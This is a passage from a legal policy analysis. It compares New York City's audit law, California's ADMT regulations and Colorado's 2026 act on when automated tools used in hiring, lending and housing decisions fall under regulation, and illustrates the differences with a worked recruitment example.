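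The two human ratings together can change the total by at most 2.68 points. A lead of just over 8 points on the machine score is worth more than that, so an applicant with such a lead always ranks higher, whatever the recruiter and manager think. If the machine scores are spread evenly between 20 and 95, about 80% of all pairs of applicants are at least that far apart.

A criterion's influence depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight. Human ratings can bunch together even when no one is trying to evade the law, for instance because interviewers dislike giving low marks or because an earlier round has removed the weak applicants. The test can also fail in the other direction. A tool with 40% of the weight, alongside three criteria at 20% each, is covered even if it gives every applicant nearly the same score and so has almost no effect on the outcome.

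The department could respond that "weighted" means actual influence, and compare the firm's past scores with its decisions to show that the tool had the most influence. This argument is possible because the rules don't define "weighted", but the word more naturally refers to the weight the employer assigned. The department would also need the firm's records to make the comparison.

An employer can also avoid the decisive-factor test by giving two tools equal weight. Schwarz (2023) described such an employer in *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz*, written for the New York Civil Liberties Union. Neither tool counts for more than the other, so neither meets the test, even if no person takes part in the decision. The employer could add that it doesn't rely solely on either tool, because it also considers the other. The department might treat the pair as a single tool, but the rules don't require it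 to.

Wright and colleagues point out that a job seeker may encounter the same tool at two employers and be protected by an audit at only one, depending on how much weight each employer gives the tool's score, which the job seeker cannot see. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce described employers that let each hiring manager decide how much to rely on a score. At such an employer, the law could cover the tool when one manager uses it but not when another does.

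*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) says that employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them. This slightly overstates their freedom, because the department can disagree with an employer and seek penalties. But Wright and colleagues describe a system that relies on complaints, and applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists. In Amsterdam, Uber had to account for its reviewers only because drivers went to court. A New York employer that decides it is not covered does not have to file its reasons anywhere. California businesses are also the first to judge whether their reviewers do enough to keep a tool outside the rules.

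### The recruiter's shortlist

In the hiring example, the firm looks clearly covered. Only the tool's ranking kept 450 applicants out of the recruiter's pile, so the firm relied solely on a simplified output. The recruiter's later choices don't exempt the firm. In an example from the city's rules, an employer that uses a tool to screen résumés early in the process needs an audit even though the tool does not make the final decision. The Chamber had asked for an exemption for software that searches résumés for qualifications, but the final rules do not contain one.

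The recruiter's choice of ten people from the top 50 is harder to classify. The recruiter saw both the scores and the files, but nobody recorded how much each counted, and no one could infer it from the ten invitations alone. There is no sign that a score overruled a conclusion the recruiter had already reached. If the firm had used the tool only at this stage, it could have decided that the law did not apply, and an investigator would have struggled to prove otherwise.

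Because the firm also used the tool to choose the 50, it needs an audit, and it may have to publish the ratio of 0.72 for women. The firm could try to avoid this by adding a criterion that every applicant meets. Suppose the job requires a driving licence and all 500 applicants have one. The firm gives the licence half of the marks and the tool's score the other half. Every applicant gets full marks for the licence, so the same 50 people rank highest and nobody opens the other 450 files. Formally, though, the firm now considers a second factor, and the tool no longer outweighs every other criterion.

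The department could call the licence a sham because it doesn't distinguish between applicants, but the department would first have to find out how the firm awards marks. In the EU, the same change would not help the firm, because Article 22 would still apply to 450 rejections made without human involvement.

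## California's test of whether a tool replaces a human decision

California's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) depend on whether a qualified person examines each case, regardless of how much weight the firm gives the tool's score. The driving-licence trick would therefore not work there.

The rules carry out the California Consumer Privacy Act, which voters expanded in 2020 through Proposition 24. The act required the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) to give people rights over businesses' use of ADMT but never defined the term, so the agency had to decide when the rules would apply. Its board approved the final rules by five votes to none on 24 July 2025. Businesses must comply with the ADMT part from 1 January 2027 (CPPA, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025), so nobody can yet study compliance as Wright and colleagues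 did in New York.

### Notice, opt-out and access

A business has duties when it uses ADMT to make a "significant decision". Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025) lists these as decisions that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or pay, or health care. The agency removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from the list during drafting.

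The business must carry out a risk assessment before it starts using the tool. It must also notify people by the time it collects the data the tool will process. The notice explains what kinds of personal information affect the output, how the business uses the output, and how it will decide about people who opt out. People can later ask for an explanation of the tool's logic and the outcome in their case. The business may leave trade secrets out of both the notice and the explanation.

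The right to opt out has large exceptions. One is for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer. Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025) describes another exception for certain decisions in education and human resources, which applies if the tool works as intended and does not discriminate. An earlier draft of the regulations required employers to evaluate the tool before relying on that exception.

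The agency also deleted a requirement to notify people after an adverse decision. If an algorithm dismisses a worker, the worker's only sign that the employer uses one may be a passage in a privacy notice received years earlier.

### From "facilitate" to "replace"

In 2023 the agency proposed to cover any system that facilitated human decision-making "in whole or in part", as the National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November* recounts. That would include almost any software a decision-maker consults. The agency's formal proposal in November 2024 required a tool to "substantially facilitate" a decision by serving as a key factor in it. The final version covers only tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making.

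The table applies each version to a tool that scores job applicants. The person in the last two columns understands the score and can change the result.

| Version | Nobody opens the file | A person studies the file and treats the score as the main factor | A person studies the file and gives the score a little weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: facilitates a decision in whole or in part | Covered | Covered | Covered |
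| 2024: key factor in a decision | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| 2025: replaces or substantially replaces a decision | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Opponents of the 2024 wording objected partly on legal grounds. One argued, in a comment that the CPPA published, that the agency was using its authority over automated decisions to regulate human ones. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, wrote that the draft exceeded the agency's powers and encroached on the work of the legislature and the governor. In February 2025, 18 state legislators from both parties told the agency that it had no authority to regulate AI, according to Privacy Daily's *Calif. Privacy Board Weighs Automated Decision Rules Next Week* (2025). Labour and privacy advocates testified that the agency did have authority over ADMT. Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution for the industry's sake,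 and the final text reflects those concerns, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*.

The board worried about lawsuits too. Wilson Sonsini's *CPPA Board Grapples with Public Concerns* (2025) describes a contentious meeting on 4 April 2025, at which board member Alastair Mactaggart said the 630 public comments contained "the very explicit blueprints" for a constitutional challenge. Staff offered three replacement definitions. The broadest, worded much like New York's law, covered scores and recommendations that "assist or replace discretionary human decisionmaking" and materially affect people. The narrowest covered only solely automated decisions. The board chose the middle option, which Mactaggart found vague, and the agency published it in May with a definition of human involvement.

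According to its Final Statement of Reasons, the California Privacy Protection Agency wanted to focus on higher-risk uses, simplify compliance and bring the state closer to other jurisdictions. The last reason holds better for Europe, which has a rule on solely automated decisions, than for Colorado, whose 2024 act already covered tools that were only a substantial factor in a decision. The agency says it may revisit the definition. Its chair, Jennifer Urban, worried in May that staff had pared the rules "to the bone" in response to business concerns, according to Privacy Daily's *Calif. Privacy Agency Provides 'More Time to Digest' Revised ADMT Draft* (2025), but she voted for them in July.

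The agency estimated that the narrower package would cost businesses $4.835 billion over ten years, down from $9.725 billion, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports from the same statement. Both totals include cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. If the ADMT rules now cost $448 million, 83% less than before, that reduction accounts for a little under half of the total saving.

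The agency put the package's benefits at $282 billion over ten years, far more than its costs. But these benefits come largely from the drop in crime the agency expects from the audits and risk assessments, according to *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The estimate is therefore no reason to prefer one definition of ADMT to another.

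### What counts as human involvement

Under California's regulation, a tool "substantially replaces" human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a decision "without human involvement". To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to "interpret and use" the output and must "review and analyze" it together with whatever else is relevant to the case. The reviewer also needs the authority to act on this analysis, including by changing the result. A clerk who confirms every result without opening the file is not involved in this sense, so the tool is automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT).

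An employer could prove that a recruiter knows how to interpret a score by producing training records or by having the recruiter explain what a score of 72 means. It might mean that the applicant resembles past employees who stayed more than a year, which is not the same as being good at the job. A recruiter who doesn't know that would probably fail the test.

However, the recruiter may not need to know how the tool arrives at its scores. Critics wanted the developer to give reviewers a thorough description of the tool's logic. The CPPA declined in *FSOR Appendix B*, its replies to the last round of public comments. The Dutch regulator's advice is more demanding on this point.

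Review and analysis are harder to prove. Software logs can show that a recruiter had a file open for three minutes, and notes can show what the recruiter thought about it. Without notes, an investigator would have little evidence of the analysis. Business commenters wanted reviewers to analyse outputs "when appropriate" instead of checking each one, and the word "relevant" changed to "necessary". The agency refused both changes, although it said a reviewer need not examine all the information. An employer that checks only a sample of its tool's rejections would therefore have trouble claiming human involvement in the rest.

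Authority to change the result is the easiest part of the test to document. A job description may be enough, or a button that lets the recruiter override the tool. The regulation doesn't require evidence that anyone has ever used this authority. It also leaves unclear whether a recruiter has it if they must justify every departure from the ranking to a sceptical manager. In the Amsterdam case, by contrast, Uber could describe its reviewers' powers, but the court still wanted examples of their use.

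The test sets no minimum time per case and no override rate. Leaving out fixed numbers makes sense, because a mortgage file takes longer to read than an application for a weekend job, and a low override rate may just reflect a good tool. Critics asked instead for a looser requirement that reviewers have "sufficient authority, resources, and time". The CPPA replied that analysing an output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources". An investigator could quote that reply against an employer whose reviewers rush. But until the agency or a court applies the test to a real case, each business will decide how much time is necessary.

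The test also doesn't address automation bias. A recruiter can understand the score, read the whole file and have full authority over the decision, and still defer to the score. The test doesn't require the employer to let the recruiter form an opinion before seeing the score.

### The self-certification objection

About 40 unions and advocacy groups objected to the new definition in a letter published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking on Risk Assessment, Cybersecurity* (2025). They argued that an employer can "self-certify itself out of coverage" by deciding that its tool does not replace human decision-making, and that "even a modicum of human involvement" would be enough to avoid coverage. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog likewise predicts in *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* that companies will point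 to people who monitor a tool "in name only".

The claim about a modicum of involvement is wrong on the text. Gedye, Schwartz and Brookman (2025), in *Comments of Consumer Reports*, cite doctors at the health insurer Cigna who, according to ProPublica, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim and could reject claims without opening the patient's file. Under the CPPA's definition those doctors would not count as involved, because they did not review the relevant information. (California has a separate rule on doctors and insurers.)

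The coalition's argument about detection is stronger. An employer that considers its tool exempt sends no ADMT notice, so applicants have little reason to complain, as in New York. The CPPA answered, correctly, that a business using ADMT "cannot self-certify out of coverage" because that would break the law, but it did not explain how it would discover the violation. The agency can investigate and impose penalties, as it did in the $1.35 million case, but it first needs a reason to look at a particular employer.

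Some employers outside the ADMT rules must still assess risks, for example if they use automated processing to infer applicants' traits from systematic observation. The agency could use these assessments to examine tools that the ADMT rules don't cover. But the assessments are not public, and the agency sees the full report only if it asks for it.

The coalition also overstates how few people the rules protect. Its letter cites the agency's estimate that 10% of businesses would have ADMT duties, and the coalition concludes that the rules would protect even fewer than 10% of workers. That doesn't follow, because the firms that automate decisions may be much larger than other firms.

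Gedye and colleagues raise a problem that would remain even if every employer applied the test honestly. They describe two tools for assessing job interviews. One gave an applicant different results when they put on glasses or a headscarf. The other gave high marks for English to someone who had answered only in German. A reviewer who listened to the second interview would notice the mistake at once, but one who watched the first could not tell that the headscarf had changed the score. Careful human review still exempts both tools, and the employer does not have to notify either applicant.

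Defenders of the narrow definition reply that a broad one would cover ordinary software. Even after the agency narrowed the definition, businesses complained that it could cover hiring platforms, inventory systems and other tools they had used for decades. Inventory systems are a poor example, because the ADMT duties apply only to significant decisions about people. A better example is a spreadsheet that adds up interviewers' marks. Its total could easily be a key factor in hiring someone, even though the spreadsheet only does arithmetic.

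The final rules exclude ordinary technologies, such as calculators and the web hosting and data storage that the National Law Review lists, only if they do not replace human decision-making. The agency rejected some commenters' view that a company deciding solely by calculator should be exempt, and it also refused to exempt the software that recruiters use to search applications for particular terms. Even a simple keyword filter can therefore be ADMT if it rejects applicants whom no person considers.

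A broader definition would not have removed the problem of self-certification. The coalition acknowledged that earlier drafts had the same problem, and Gedye and colleagues had already warned that businesses would read "key factor" narrowly. Under the "key factor" draft, an employer could have avoided the rules by claiming that the score didn't matter much. The current definition lets a tool have far more influence before the rules apply, because an employer can rely on the score as much as it likes if a competent person examines each case. That condition is probably easier to check, though, since an investigator can find out whether someone opened a file more easily than how much a score influenced them.

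### The hiring example in California

The tool that rejected 450 applicants without anyone opening their files is very probably ADMT. Littler's *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations* notes that hiring is a significant decision. The recruiter had the authority to reinstate any of the 450 but reviewed neither their scores nor their applications. The firm might argue that the only decision was which ten people to interview, and that the recruiter was involved in it. But the agency's answer about search software suggests that the agency would treat the earlier screening as a decision too.

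The recruiter's choice among the top 50 probably falls outside the rules because the recruiter saw each score, spent two minutes on each file and was free to invite anyone. The firm would need to show that the recruiter understood the scores, and the agency might question whether two minutes was enough. If the firm had only 50 applicants and a qualified recruiter read every file, the tool could account for 90% of each applicant's marks and still be exempt, although New York would require an audit of the same tool.

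Because the tool also screens out the other 450 applicants, the firm must assess the risks. It must also notify all 500, since it cannot know in advance whom the tool will reject. It might not have to let them opt out, but to rely on the hiring exception it would have to maintain that the tool does not discriminate, and women reached the top 50 at 0.72 times the rate of men. That ratio doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, but it makes the exception risky to rely on. The firm could offer appeals to a human reviewer instead.

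The firm could also try to fall outside the rules by having the recruiter open the other 450 files. At two minutes each, this would take 15 hours, or $750 per vacancy if the recruiter costs $50 an hour. The agency's estimate of compliance costs comes to about $8,600 a year for an average covered firm, so with more than 11 such vacancies a year, reading the files at that pace would cost more than complying. If the recruiter spent only 20 seconds on each file, however, it would take two and a half hours and cost $125, which is cheaper than complying for a firm with up to 68 vacancies a year. The agency would probably say that 20 seconds is too short to analyse an application, but it would first have to find out how long the recruiter took.

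## Colorado's test of material influence

In California, an employer can stay outside the ADMT rules if a qualified recruiter studies every file. Colorado's act covers a tool whose output "materially influences" a consequential decision, even if a person reads the file and makes the final choice. But the rules that Colorado's attorney general is writing to clarify the act may create an exception similar to California's.

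In 2024 Colorado passed an act against algorithmic discrimination that applied when an AI system was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. According to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, the legislature later postponed it to 30 June 2026. The act never took effect, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed and replaced it. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*, the new act omits mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care, among other things. Most of the remaining provisions concern telling people that a tool affected a decision and letting them challenge the result. The new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, the day California's ADMT duties begin.

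Under the 2024 act, an AI system only had to assist a decision and be capable of altering it to count as a "substantial factor", as Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* explains. The new act requires an actual effect on the decision, so its test is stricter in that respect, even though "more than trivial" sounds broader than "substantial". Suppose a landlord's software gives an applicant a low score, but the landlord rejects the applicant for owning dogs in a building that bans pets. The 2024 act would probably have covered the software because the score could have changed the decision, although it didn't.

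### What the act covers and what it leaves out

The Colorado General Assembly defined "materially influence" in two parts. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning one large enough to matter. It must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

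It is unclear what "affects the outcome" requires. Suppose a scholarship committee reads 200 applications in the order a tool ranks them, and picks the same 20 students it would have picked from an unsorted pile. The list of examples suggests that ranking the students is enough, but the word "outcome" suggests that the ranking has to change who wins a scholarship.

Several exclusions narrow the act further. It excludes ordinary software such as calculators, databases, spell-checkers, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. A spreadsheet that adds up interviewers' marks is therefore exempt in Colorado as long as somebody analyses it, while California's definition covers it if nobody reviews the result. The act also excludes fraud prevention, advertising and routine customer-service triage. Hospitals and other organisations under federal health-privacy law are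 exempt from most of the act, except when they act as employers.

Another exclusion covers tools that a person uses "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information. Its reference to "human review of administrative processing" is a little garbled. A clearer companion exclusion covers summaries for human review if the system doesn't also produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision.

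A language model that condenses a ten-page job application into a paragraph fits both exclusions, but it no longer qualifies for them if it adds "strong candidate" at the end. Many summaries fall between these two cases. A recruiter may react the same way to "four jobs in six years", which is a fact, and "patchy employment history", which is a judgment. The attorney general's August proposals define an inference to include "any opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion", which would seem to cover the second phrase.

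Colorado also excludes chatbots that give consumers information, make recommendations or answer questions, on two conditions. Nobody may have marketed, configured or intended the chatbot for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable-use policy must prohibit such use. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot can easily meet its side of both conditions by advertising the product for other uses and adding a sentence to its terms.

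If a recruiter then pastes 30 CVs into the chatbot and asks for the best five, the employer would struggle to rely on the vendor's policy. The first condition fails if "a person" intended the chatbot for such a decision, and an employer that plans to choose interviewees this way appears to be such a person. If the recruiter acted alone, the employer could say it had no such intention, and the text doesn't make clear whether the recruiter's own intention counts. The policy gives the vendor much better protection, because the vendor's disclosure duties apply only if it marketed or licensed the product for such decisions, and the act limits its liability for discrimination to uses it intended or contracted for. These exclusions are harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

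Unlike California's rules, the act has no minimum size for a deployer, and it applies to non-profit organisations (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A small charity that hires one person a year has the same basic duties as a bank.

### A reviewer who does not default to the output

A deployer must give notice that it uses a covered tool, though a prominent public notice is enough. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe, in plain language, the decision and the tool's role in it. That person can then ask for the personal data behind the decision, correct factual errors and, where commercially reasonable, obtain "meaningful human review".

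Under the act's definition of this review, the reviewer must have training for the task and the authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must consider relevant available primary evidence, such as the application itself, and must know the tool's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data it takes in and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must also be someone who "does not default to the system output".

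California's test of human involvement has nothing like that last condition, so Colorado's definition deals more directly with automation bias. But the condition is hard to enforce as it stands, because a low override rate may just mean that the tool is accurate.

The attorney general's first draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, is meant to make the condition easier to check. Deployers would have to keep timestamps, a list of the evidence the reviewer had, and a written justification for upholding or changing the result. No ADMT could assist in the review. Where feasible, the reviewer would be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Managers could not steer reviewers, and deployers would have to protect reviewers from retaliation, which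 the staff of the Polish employment offices evidently were not protected from.

One of the draft's examples is hard to reconcile with this. A shop refuses a customer its store credit card, and the customer asks for a human review. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal. According to the Colorado Department of Law, the reviewer doesn't have to look at the underlying evidence because the software "functioned as expected". But confirming a result because the software produced it correctly is very close to defaulting to the output. The department could answer that the credit score is the relevant evidence, but the score comes from another company's algorithm, which nobody in the example checks against the customer's real finances.

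### Two standards for a factor too small to matter

The act allows the attorney general to clarify "materially influence" through presumptions, examples and objective indicators. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law asked the public to comment on two versions of this clarification in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the choice between them determines whether some of the most common recruiting tools fall under the law.

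Standard 1 exempts an output only if it had a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome. An output can be covered even if other factors mattered more. An investigator would consider whether the decision-maker looked at the output before deciding, saw the primary evidence or only the output, and judged independently, and whether the decision matches the output.

Standard 2 exempts any output that was not a substantial factor. An output may qualify if other, independent factors played a "significantly larger role". The investigator looks at whether the decision-maker analysed other information, whether the output mattered significantly less than that information, and whether that information fits the outcome. The decision-maker's understanding of the subject and authority to change the decision also count. These last two concern the person rather than the tool, and they closely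 resemble California's test.

The marking scheme from the loan example shows how much the standards differ. The New York column applies the city's decisive-factor test as if that test governed lending.

| Weight of the machine score | New York's decisive-factor test | Colorado, Standard 1 | Colorado, Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points, with no other factor above 25 | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
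| 20 points, with income at 35 | Not covered | Covered | Unclear |
| 5 points | Not covered | Covered if 5% is more than trifling | Not covered |

In every row, Colorado's act would still require the score to affect the outcome.

Standard 2 is unclear because the draft doesn't state whether to compare the output with each of the other factors separately or with all of them together. The text suggests comparing it with all of them together, since it refers to "the other information" as a whole. On that reading, even the machine score with 30 points is compared with the remaining 70, so a lender could argue that the other information played a significantly larger role, although no single item counted for more than the machine score. The department could reply that a factor worth 30% is plainly substantial, and it would be strange if Colorado's test exempted a tool that New York's much-criticised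 test covers, but the wording still leaves room for the lender's argument.

Standard 2 also revives a phrase that the legislature had just repealed, but without its loose 2024 definition. In ordinary English, a factor worth a fifth of the marks is neither trivial nor "de minimis", so a court might doubt that the attorney general can read the act this way. The department says it based both standards on the act's wording, how Colorado law interprets "de minimis" and the comments it received.

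### The presumption of influence

Both standards include the same presumption, which applies when a tool narrows the options, sets a threshold, or produces a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference. The output counts as a material influence, unless the deployer produces evidence to the contrary, if it meets three conditions. It must concern the individual in question. It must be consistent with the outcome. And the decision-maker must have reviewed it before or while deciding, or someone must have used it to screen the data that reached the decision-maker.

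New York has no such presumption, so the investigator has to show how much a score affected the decision. In Colorado, the deployer would have to explain why a refusal that followed a low score was not influenced by the score, and without records it would have little evidence.

Byte Back (2026), a privacy-law blog, notes that the standards differ mainly in how hard the presumption is to rebut. Under Standard 1, the deployer can show that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before the output was available, never saw the output, or decided against it. It also helps to show that the decision rested on a documented and consistently applied criterion, such as a minimum grade average, or to offer other persuasive evidence of independence. Under Standard 2, the deployer can show that someone with the necessary understanding and authority independently reviewed substantial other information,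 and that this information fits the outcome.

Suppose a letting agent opens an application and sees a tenant score of 40 out of 100. The agent then reads the applicant's payslips and references and refuses the application because the pay looks low for the rent. Under Standard 2, the agency has a good case that the score was not a material influence, because the agent read and understood substantial evidence, could have accepted the applicant, and made a decision consistent with the low pay. Standard 1 is much harder for the agency to meet. The agent saw the score first, recorded no earlier judgment and applied no fixed income limit, so the agency would need some other persuasive evidence that the decision was independent of the score.

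The Standard 2 evidence does not cover the order in which the agent saw the score and the payslip. Yet a score seen first can influence how someone reads a payslip, as the Dutch regulator recognises in its advice. An agent who thinks the pay looks low might have thought it adequate with a score of 90 beside it. Researchers can measure this influence in experiments, but a regulator cannot measure it from one file and one refusal.

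### The October draft, the hearing and the lawsuit

Business groups generally preferred Standard 2. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* recommended it. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, also recommended it but wanted a stronger version. Before the draft appeared, CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, had complained that the act's "non-de minimis" threshold was significantly lower than California's.

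The department published an interim draft on 6 October that adopted Standard 2, according to Crenshaw (2026), who wrote to the attorney general for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The draft kept the presumption. It also accepted some evidence that the August notice had listed only under Standard 1, so a deployer can now point to consistently applied hard cut-offs, as well as independent review and "other contemporaneous evidence". A judgment the agent recorded before seeing the score would presumably qualify.

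The attorney general heard from both sides at a public hearing on 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups pressed for changes that day, citing possible conflicts with existing laws and the short time to comply. The department had said in August that it might revise the rules after the hearing.

The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt final rules on disclosures and consumer rights, a deadline listed on the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. Rules on material influence are optional under the act. Without them, businesses and courts would have to work out for themselves what the act means by "non-de minimis factor". Davis Polk suggests that the act takes effect only if the rules are ready in time, but the act's effective-date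 clause contains no such condition.

A lawsuit adds some uncertainty. In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged the 2024 act in federal court, and on 27 April the attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, describes enforcement as still suspended in October. The suspension probably will not protect anyone who breaks the new act in January, because it was agreed more than two weeks before that act became law. In a letter accompanying the October draft, Crenshaw reports, the department also said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", which suggests that it expects to do some enforcement. xAI could still try to extend its challenge to the new act.

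Even without the lawsuit, enforcement may be light. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's disclosure and review duties, and until 2030 a deployer generally gets 60 days to fix a violation first, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The act covers lenders, landlords, employers and schools across the state, but the Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 for the first year, assuming the act would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

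Connecticut's CART Act began to apply on 1 October 2026, and employers must now disclose whether AI was involved in layoffs when they file the notices that federal law requires before mass layoffs, as Mills reports. "Involved" could cover more than Colorado's test does. A layoff may involve AI because software picks whom to dismiss, or because a chatbot now does the work of a whole department. Colorado's act could cover the software that picks people, but it would not normally cover the decision to close the department, because no output about any individual employee played a part in it.

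### Does agreement prove influence?

Crenshaw argues that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as the tool for independent reasons meets all three conditions. This happens more often the more accurate the tool is.

Suppose a tool recommends refusing 80 out of 100 loan applications. A loan officer glances at the recommendations, ignores them and refuses 80 applicants for unrelated reasons. By chance alone, about 64 of those refusals will match the tool's recommendations. The presumption would apply to those 64 even though the tool influenced none of them. The number will be higher if both the officer and the tool are good at spotting bad risks.

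But the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence. The bank knows what the loan officer read and when, while the applicant knows only that the bank refused the loan. If the officer really did work independently, the bank can easily show it under Standard 2. Independent review is the main way to rebut the presumption, so Crenshaw's claim that the presumption seemingly removes the incentive to conduct human review is hard to accept. The presumption does give banks an incentive to keep notes, which burdens them. A bank must decide within 30 days of each refusal whether to send disclosures, long before any investigator asks for evidence.

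The Chamber would drop the condition about agreement and ask directly about the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent analysis. The resulting test would closely resemble California's and have the same problem of self-certification.

Perhaps a better criticism is that many outputs are neither consistent nor inconsistent with a decision. If interview software describes an applicant as "reserved and analytical" and the firm hires someone else, nobody can say whether the description was consistent with the rejection. The presumption works well for scores and recommendations, but much less well for the kind of prose language models produce.

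### Cut-offs, sorting and responsibility

Fixed rules raise a different problem that is important to lenders. Under a credit policy, software might automatically reject anyone with an income below $30,000 before a loan officer sees the application. Crenshaw wants the department to confirm that software applying such criteria is not covered, because people set the criteria and the software has no discretion.

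This is reasonable if the software only checks a fact that the lender has already decided is essential. The managers who wrote the policy effectively made the decision, and a clerk checking by hand would reach the same result. But the act's definition of ADMT doesn't depend on discretion. It covers technology that uses computation to generate an output, including a classification, that someone uses in a decision about a person. The August draft was inconsistent. It listed a minimum grade average as evidence against influence, but one of its examples of a covered tool checks whether a home buyer's income is above $75,000, the limit for a grant.

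It also matters what the cut-off applies to. If a lender refuses everyone whose machine-generated risk score is below 600, the cut-off is fixed and the software that enforces it only compares each score with 600. But the risk score still determines who gets a loan. An exemption for fixed cut-offs that treated risk scores the same as incomes would therefore exempt some of the most automated decisions.

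SIFMA wants the department to recognise that "automated out-sorting for human review" does not materially influence a decision. Suppose a brokerage's software approves 900 of 1,000 account applications and sends the other 100 to staff, who refuse 40. Staff made every refusal, but an applicant's chance of being refused was 40% if the software sent the application to them and zero otherwise.

Whether the sorting influenced those 40 refusals depends on what the staff saw. They may well have judged each applicant afresh if they received complete files with no sign of what the software had flagged, but probably not if each file arrived with a red warning. A blanket exemption would treat both offices the same. It would also need careful wording to exclude the hiring example, in which the tool sends 50 applicants for human review and the other 450 receive none.

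Consumer groups think the drafts already concede too much. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) testified at the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Standard 2 gives this criticism some support, because nearly all the evidence that rebuts its presumption comes from the deployer, whose managers can write "reviewed application independently" on every file in a few seconds.

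Deployers would still have more to explain in Colorado than in New York. Under the August draft, a deployer breaks the disclosure rule if it cannot explain how the tool influenced the decision, so an employer could not just call its process holistic. In one sample disclosure, the Colorado Department of Law treats a tool as covered when its score has the same weight as the scores from human interviewers. New York's decisive-factor test exempts a tool with equal weight.

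### The hiring example under both standards

The recruiter never opened the files of the 450 applicants outside the tool's top 50. The tool ranked each of them, the firm used the ranking to decide which files the recruiter saw, and each rejection is consistent with a low rank. The presumption therefore applies to all 450.

Standard 1 requires evidence that the output played no real part in the decision, and here it was the whole reason for the rejections. The firm could point out that the recruiter never viewed those 450 scores, which the August notice lists as possible evidence against influence, but that wouldn't be enough to meet the standard. Standard 2 doesn't help the firm either, because the recruiter reviewed no other information about these people. In a very similar example in the August draft, an employer uses a covered tool to pick 10 of 87 applicants for interview and has to notify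 the other 77.

The 40 rejected applicants in the top 50 are harder cases. The firm might argue that the tool recommended all 50 for interview, so each rejection went against its advice and the presumption doesn't apply. But the recruiter also saw the scores within the 50 and rejected everyone ranked below twelfth. Those 38 rejections are consistent with the ranking. The recruiter rejected the other two despite their high rank, so the presumption probably doesn't apply to them.

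To rebut the presumption for the 38 under Standard 1, the firm would need evidence that the recruiter judged them independently. It would probably fail, because the recruiter saw the scores from the start and recorded no opinion before seeing them. Under Standard 2 it would have a reasonable chance. The recruiter read each file, had full authority over the invitations and presumably understood the job. The firm would still have to show that the files themselves supported the rejections, and persuade the department that two minutes was long enough for an independent review.

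| Applicants | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 450 whose files nobody opened | Material influence | Material influence |
| 38 rejected from ranks 13 to 50 | Probably material influence | Possibly exempt |
| 2 rejected from the top 12 | No presumption | No presumption |

Under either standard, the firm must give notice that it uses the tool, because the tool materially influenced 450 decisions. It would have to send about 488 explanations under Standard 1 and perhaps 450 under Standard 2. If 45 of the rejected applicants asked for human review and each review took 20 minutes, including writing the reasons, the reviews would take 15 hours. The firm could refuse to do them to the extent that they were not commercially reasonable, but under the August draft it would have to prove that they were not.

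Standard 1 would give the firm a reason to change how it uses the scores. It could shuffle the 50 files and have the recruiter record ten names before seeing the scores. If the recruiter replaced two names after seeing them, the tool would have influenced the results of four applicants, two who gained an interview and two who lost one. For the other 46, the recorded list would be good evidence that the recruiter decided alone.

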